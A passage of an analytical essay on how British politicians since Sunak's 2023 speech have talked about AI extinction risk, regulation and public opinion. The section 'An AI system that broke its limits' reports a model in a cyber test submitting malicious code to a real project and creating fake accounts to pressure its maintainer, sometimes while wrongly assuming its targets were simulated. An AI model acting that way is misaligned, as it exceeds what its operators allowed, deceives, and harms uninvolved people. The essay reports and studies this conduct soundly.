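Anthony Cohn, an AI researcher at Leeds and the Alan Turing Institute, combined the two positions. He told the centre that existential risks were "certainly not imminent", which agreed in substance with Sunak's reassurance, though he did not mention it. But he thought work on regulation should start at once, because international agreements take a long time to reach and because deepfakes threatened the following year's elections. He expressly rejected waiting until people fully understood the technology. Cohn's comment shows that little of Sunak's policy followed from his reassurance, since someone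 can believe there is no danger this year and still conclude that work on regulation should begin now.

The critics also disagreed about what Sunak had emphasised. Cook thought the speech used talk of extinction to distract people. Gopal Ramchurn, an AI researcher at Southampton, thought it showed the government moving away from existential risks towards "more real risks" such as misuse. Ramchurn's reading is closer to the text, since most of the dangers Sunak listed were forms of misuse, though Cook's is perhaps closer to what the newspapers printed.

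None of these scientists gave evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from other harms, which is an empirical question. Sunak had said that the AI Safety Institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and some of the same tests could help with both. But time and money are limited, and a summit can discuss only so much. Computer Weekly reported that Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI, speaking at a Royal Society event the day before the speech, complained of attention going to a "small basket of speculative risks". At the same event, Gina Neff of Cambridge said that the summit's agenda did not include questions about who would hold economic power.

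Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said that researchers, many of them women, had been warning about AI for years, but that Sunak took an interest only when powerful men with ties to big technology companies began to talk about risks they had helped create. Sunak had cited the developers' warnings as a reason for leaders to act, but Véliz thought the developers' conflicts of interest made them the wrong people to advise governments on regulation. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, told Griffin that "talking about extinction without specifics is really not scientific", and that scientists do not settle debates by public petition. That is a fair criticism of the extinction statement, but less so of the government's papers, which did go into specifics.

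### The political reply

Labour, the main opposition party, attacked the policy that came with Sunak's reassurance, not the reassurance itself. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, the party said that in government it would urgently bring in binding requirements for companies developing powerful AI. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), companies would have to notify the government before training a model above a certain level of capability and carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

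In the *New Statesman* that morning, Hayward (2023) argued that Labour's preference for regulation better matched voters' caution. He described Sunak's strategy as light regulation and public investment, intended to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies. According to *The case for a little AI regulation*, in the American newsletter Platformer, Sunak had "played up the potential for existential risk" but had taken a light-touch, business-friendly approach to the law.

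Sunak's defence was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had already answered this in his comments on the speech. He called the idea that people did not understand AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how it worked and how to reduce its risks. He also pointed out that governments had regulated ahead of technology before, citing the 1995 European data protection directive, which set rules for automated decisions long before modern AI existed. His argument is strong for privacy and discrimination, where lawmakers know what they want to protect regardless of the technology. It is less convincing for loss of control, because in 2023 there was no agreed way to measure the abilities that a law would need to restrict.

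Labour's plan to require companies to notify the government before training began avoided part of that difficulty, because no one would have had to predict what a model would be able to do. They would only have had to agree on which models were large or capable enough to count. The plan would also have given ministers a chance to step in before a dangerous model existed, which is what the *i*'s reporter had asked Sunak about at the Royal Society.

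## What Sunak and later governments have said since

Sunak again warned against alarmism on 2 November 2023, a week after the speech and on the second day of the Bletchley summit. He said that people in the industry disagreed and that "we can't be certain". But he said there was a case that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", and that leaders therefore had to act.

This was slightly stronger than what he had said in October at the Royal Society. There he had called loss of control "most unlikely" and had quoted other people's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but at Bletchley he made the comparison himself.

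*Rishi Sunak warns on Terminator AI threat to nuclear systems* (McElroy, 2023), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *The National*, said that Sunak had "sided with catastrophist visions" of AI. McElroy quoted Sunak's remark about disagreement in the industry but left out his warning against alarmism. McElroy also garbled Sunak's comparison. Sunak had said that the risk might be as large as that from pandemics and nuclear war, but the article's opening sentence has him wanting regulation to stop AI from going rogue and causing "pandemics and nuclear war". Sunak had actually spoken of "steps to protect people", and the step he announced that day was an agreement with leading companies and other governments to test new models before release.

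Michelle Donelan, his science secretary, was calmer. When asked about machines taking over, she said AI could lead to that but there were "several stages before that". Sunak had not given this reason for calm in October. It is a better reason than disagreement among experts, as long as people can tell when AI has reached the next stage.

### Sunak out of office

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 but stayed in Parliament. He also advises Anthropic, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs, according to *Rishi Sunak is giving advice to CEOs on AI* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic is one of the three companies whose heads he met in May 2023.

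Sunak gave a keynote in Delhi in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. The Tribune's *No better place than India to discuss AI transformation* reports that he praised India's digital infrastructure and its public's optimism about AI. The Tribune's *Enormous optimism and trust in India* (2026) reports that he said in a conversation with Alexandr Wang of Meta that in Western countries "anxiety is still the dominant feeling towards AI", and that closing this "confidence gap" was partly a task for policy. He came closest to the subject of his 2023 speech when he welcomed the creation of AI security institutes. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI can do many things but can't fix Delhi traffic* (2026), he said they helped to manage some of the risks and "to get people reassured about them". None of these remarks deals with extinction or loss of control.

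Sunak discussed AI again in an interview with *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, published between 12 May and 22 June 2026, while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. "I wish I had done more on it," he said of his time in office, and he wished he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming" (Elliott, 2026, *Rishi Sunak On AI*).

Sunak's regret was about preparing families, workers and public services for economic change, not about having told people not to lose sleep. Extinction and loss of control do not come up in the interview, and he did not withdraw anything he had said about them in 2023. He wished he had offered more reassurance, because there was "a lot of anxiety out there".

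Sunak had become more pessimistic about jobs. He said new technologies had always created enough new work in the end, but AI might be an exception because it was spreading faster and could affect more industries. Electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months, so many jobs could disappear before new ones replaced them. People who lost jobs to earlier technologies could move to industries that those technologies had not touched, but AI may leave fewer such industries. Sunak called "this time it's different" some of the most dangerous words in the English language, but he thought the possibility was plausible enough that a leader should not "just assume the best".

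Sunak had made a similar argument about extinction in 2023, but this time he gave the public different advice. People worried about their jobs can retrain, and he urged workers to learn to use AI while they still had time.

He also gave a new reason for wanting people to be calm. If distrust persisted in the West, he said, AI would be "regulated or banned or just not adopted" and its benefits would be lost. This argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is, so it is not evidence about whether people are safe.

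Sunak's advisory work gives readers some reason for caution, since companies that sell AI gain when people trust it. Elliott describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". But his employers' interests do not explain everything he says. Elliott likens his pessimism about jobs to that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also signed the extinction statement, so at least one of the companies Sunak advises does not usually play down concerns about AI.

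### A change of tone in government

Sunak told Elliott that Starmer's ministers were broadly doing the right things and had largely kept to his own hands-off approach. Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister in July 2026, and ministers soon spoke differently about AI. In September, after warnings of an "extinction-level event", the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called on countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*).

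In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said he understood why people were anxious about their jobs and their children's future, and added, "I feel that concern, that anxiety, too." This differs from Sunak's assurance that the public did not need to worry, although at that point in the speech Narayan was discussing people's livelihoods, not their survival. He said the government took the industry's recent predictions "extremely seriously". He also spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", whereas Sunak had mentioned superintelligence only when discussing the most unlikely cases.

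Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports him saying that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Prime Minister's Office's official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quotes him as saying that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

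The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham also said it was not "all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist. Three years after Sunak, a Labour prime minister was repeating one of his two remarks almost word for word, but he did not put the danger off as Sunak had with "right now". Burnham wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a compact on AI at its November 2027 summit, but acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

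Burnham was relying on the institute that Sunak had set up. Its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had written to him the day before, and he asked them to publish their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

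The statement is careful. The directors gave no probability, and they wrote, in the passages journalists quoted, of "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean much less than extinction. Like the officials of 2023, they worried mainly about systems that did not yet exist. But the officials were describing AI agents that got stuck in loops, while de Zoete and Burnikell were describing companies that already used AI to build their next models.

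In *Burnham*, Self (2026) quotes the directors as warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Sunak had said that the government would be better placed to choose the right action once the risks were apparent. If the directors are right, the risks could become apparent too late, and Donelan's several stages could pass very quickly.

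Burnham's proposals had changed less than his tone. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The latest budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI and into cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, whereas Sunak's taskforce had started with £100 million. But Burnham still only asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. The bill he promised to pass covers cyber security in essential services and data centres, not the training of powerful models, although Narayan had said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

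An international agreement would also need the United States, where most leading developers are based. ABC News contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

Burnham told the same committee that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This misuse shows that some of the other dangers on Sunak's list had grown, but it is not evidence of a loss of control over AI, because people were directing the tools.

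### An AI system that broke its limits

An incident in the institute's own testing is more relevant to loss of control. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model taking a cyber security test, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even where, if they asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

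The incident shows that a capable AI system can go beyond what its operators intended and act against strangers, and that it may do so even if it correctly says who would be harmed. In 2023, this kind of failure was largely confined to theory and simple laboratory games. The incident is a small example of losing control, because for a time the system did something its operators had not approved and would have stopped.

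Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. This does not show how often such actions would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. People also did not lose control for long. The institute's staff discovered what had happened, published a report within weeks and changed the way they test. The model was trying to finish a task that people had given it. Cheating at a task is a different problem from seeking lasting power over people, though both may involve deception.

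Extinction is much further off than either. Officials in 2023 thought it would require control of critical systems. An attempt to slip bad code into one software project falls far short of that, and nobody could calculate a probability of extinction from it.

But it does remove the reassurance that a model that misbehaves in a test knew the situation was artificial and would have acted better in real life. Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and in the original incident it was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

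### Whether people were worried

Polls show roughly how worried the public was, but their questions differ so much that the figures are easy to misuse. In about June 2023, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were chosen by 17 per cent, up from 7 per cent in February 2022 (YouGov, 2023). Many more chose nuclear war (55 per cent), climate change (38 per cent) and pandemics (29 per cent). Around one in ten expected an extinction event in their own lifetime, and that proportion had not risen, so opinion had shifted more on what might cause extinction than on whether it would happen soon.

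In the week of the Bletchley summit, YouGov asked people what came to mind first when they thought about AI. Only 18 per cent said the risks to humanity's survival, while 50 per cent said effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society. These figures had changed little since May, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, despite months of headlines about extinction.

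In December 2025, 75 per cent of UK adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Of all those asked, 29 per cent were very concerned and 45 per cent somewhat concerned, while 20 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. YouGov ran two online surveys on AI that month, of 1,287 and 1,187 adults, weighted to represent the country.

The 18 per cent in 2023 and the 75 per cent in 2025 come from different questions, so they don't show that worry rose by that much. In 2023 people had to think of extinction unprompted or rank AI against nuclear war, while in 2025 YouGov suggested the threat to them and asked how concerned they were. Somebody could also be concerned about a threat that might "eventually" arise and still agree with Sunak that it was nothing to lose sleep over right now.

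The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, has better evidence of a trend because it repeated the same question, though it asked about benefit, not fear. The share of adults who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14 per cent in November 2023 to 27 per cent in June 2026. The share who expected to benefit hardly changed (38 per cent, then 36 per cent), so most of the new pessimists seem to have had no firm view before. In September 2026, after another round of warnings, YouGov published an article headed *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

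McElroy cited a YouGov poll from the time of the summit in which 42 per cent of the public had not very much confidence that governments could rein in AI, and 29 per cent had none at all. YouGov reported that week that 14 per cent were confident in British governments' ability to regulate AI. These figures suggest that few people would have accepted Sunak's main reason for staying calm, which was that the government was keeping them safe. They do not show that people were losing sleep, because a person can lack confidence in ministers without being worried about AI.

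People seem to have worried more about work. In King's College London's 2026 survey, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, 69 per cent of workers were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, and 57 per cent of the public expected widespread unemployment. Half the public were already thinking first of jobs and everyday life in the autumn of 2023, when Sunak told them not to lose sleep over extinction. He later came to share their concern, and told Elliott he wished he had said more about jobs, not extinction.
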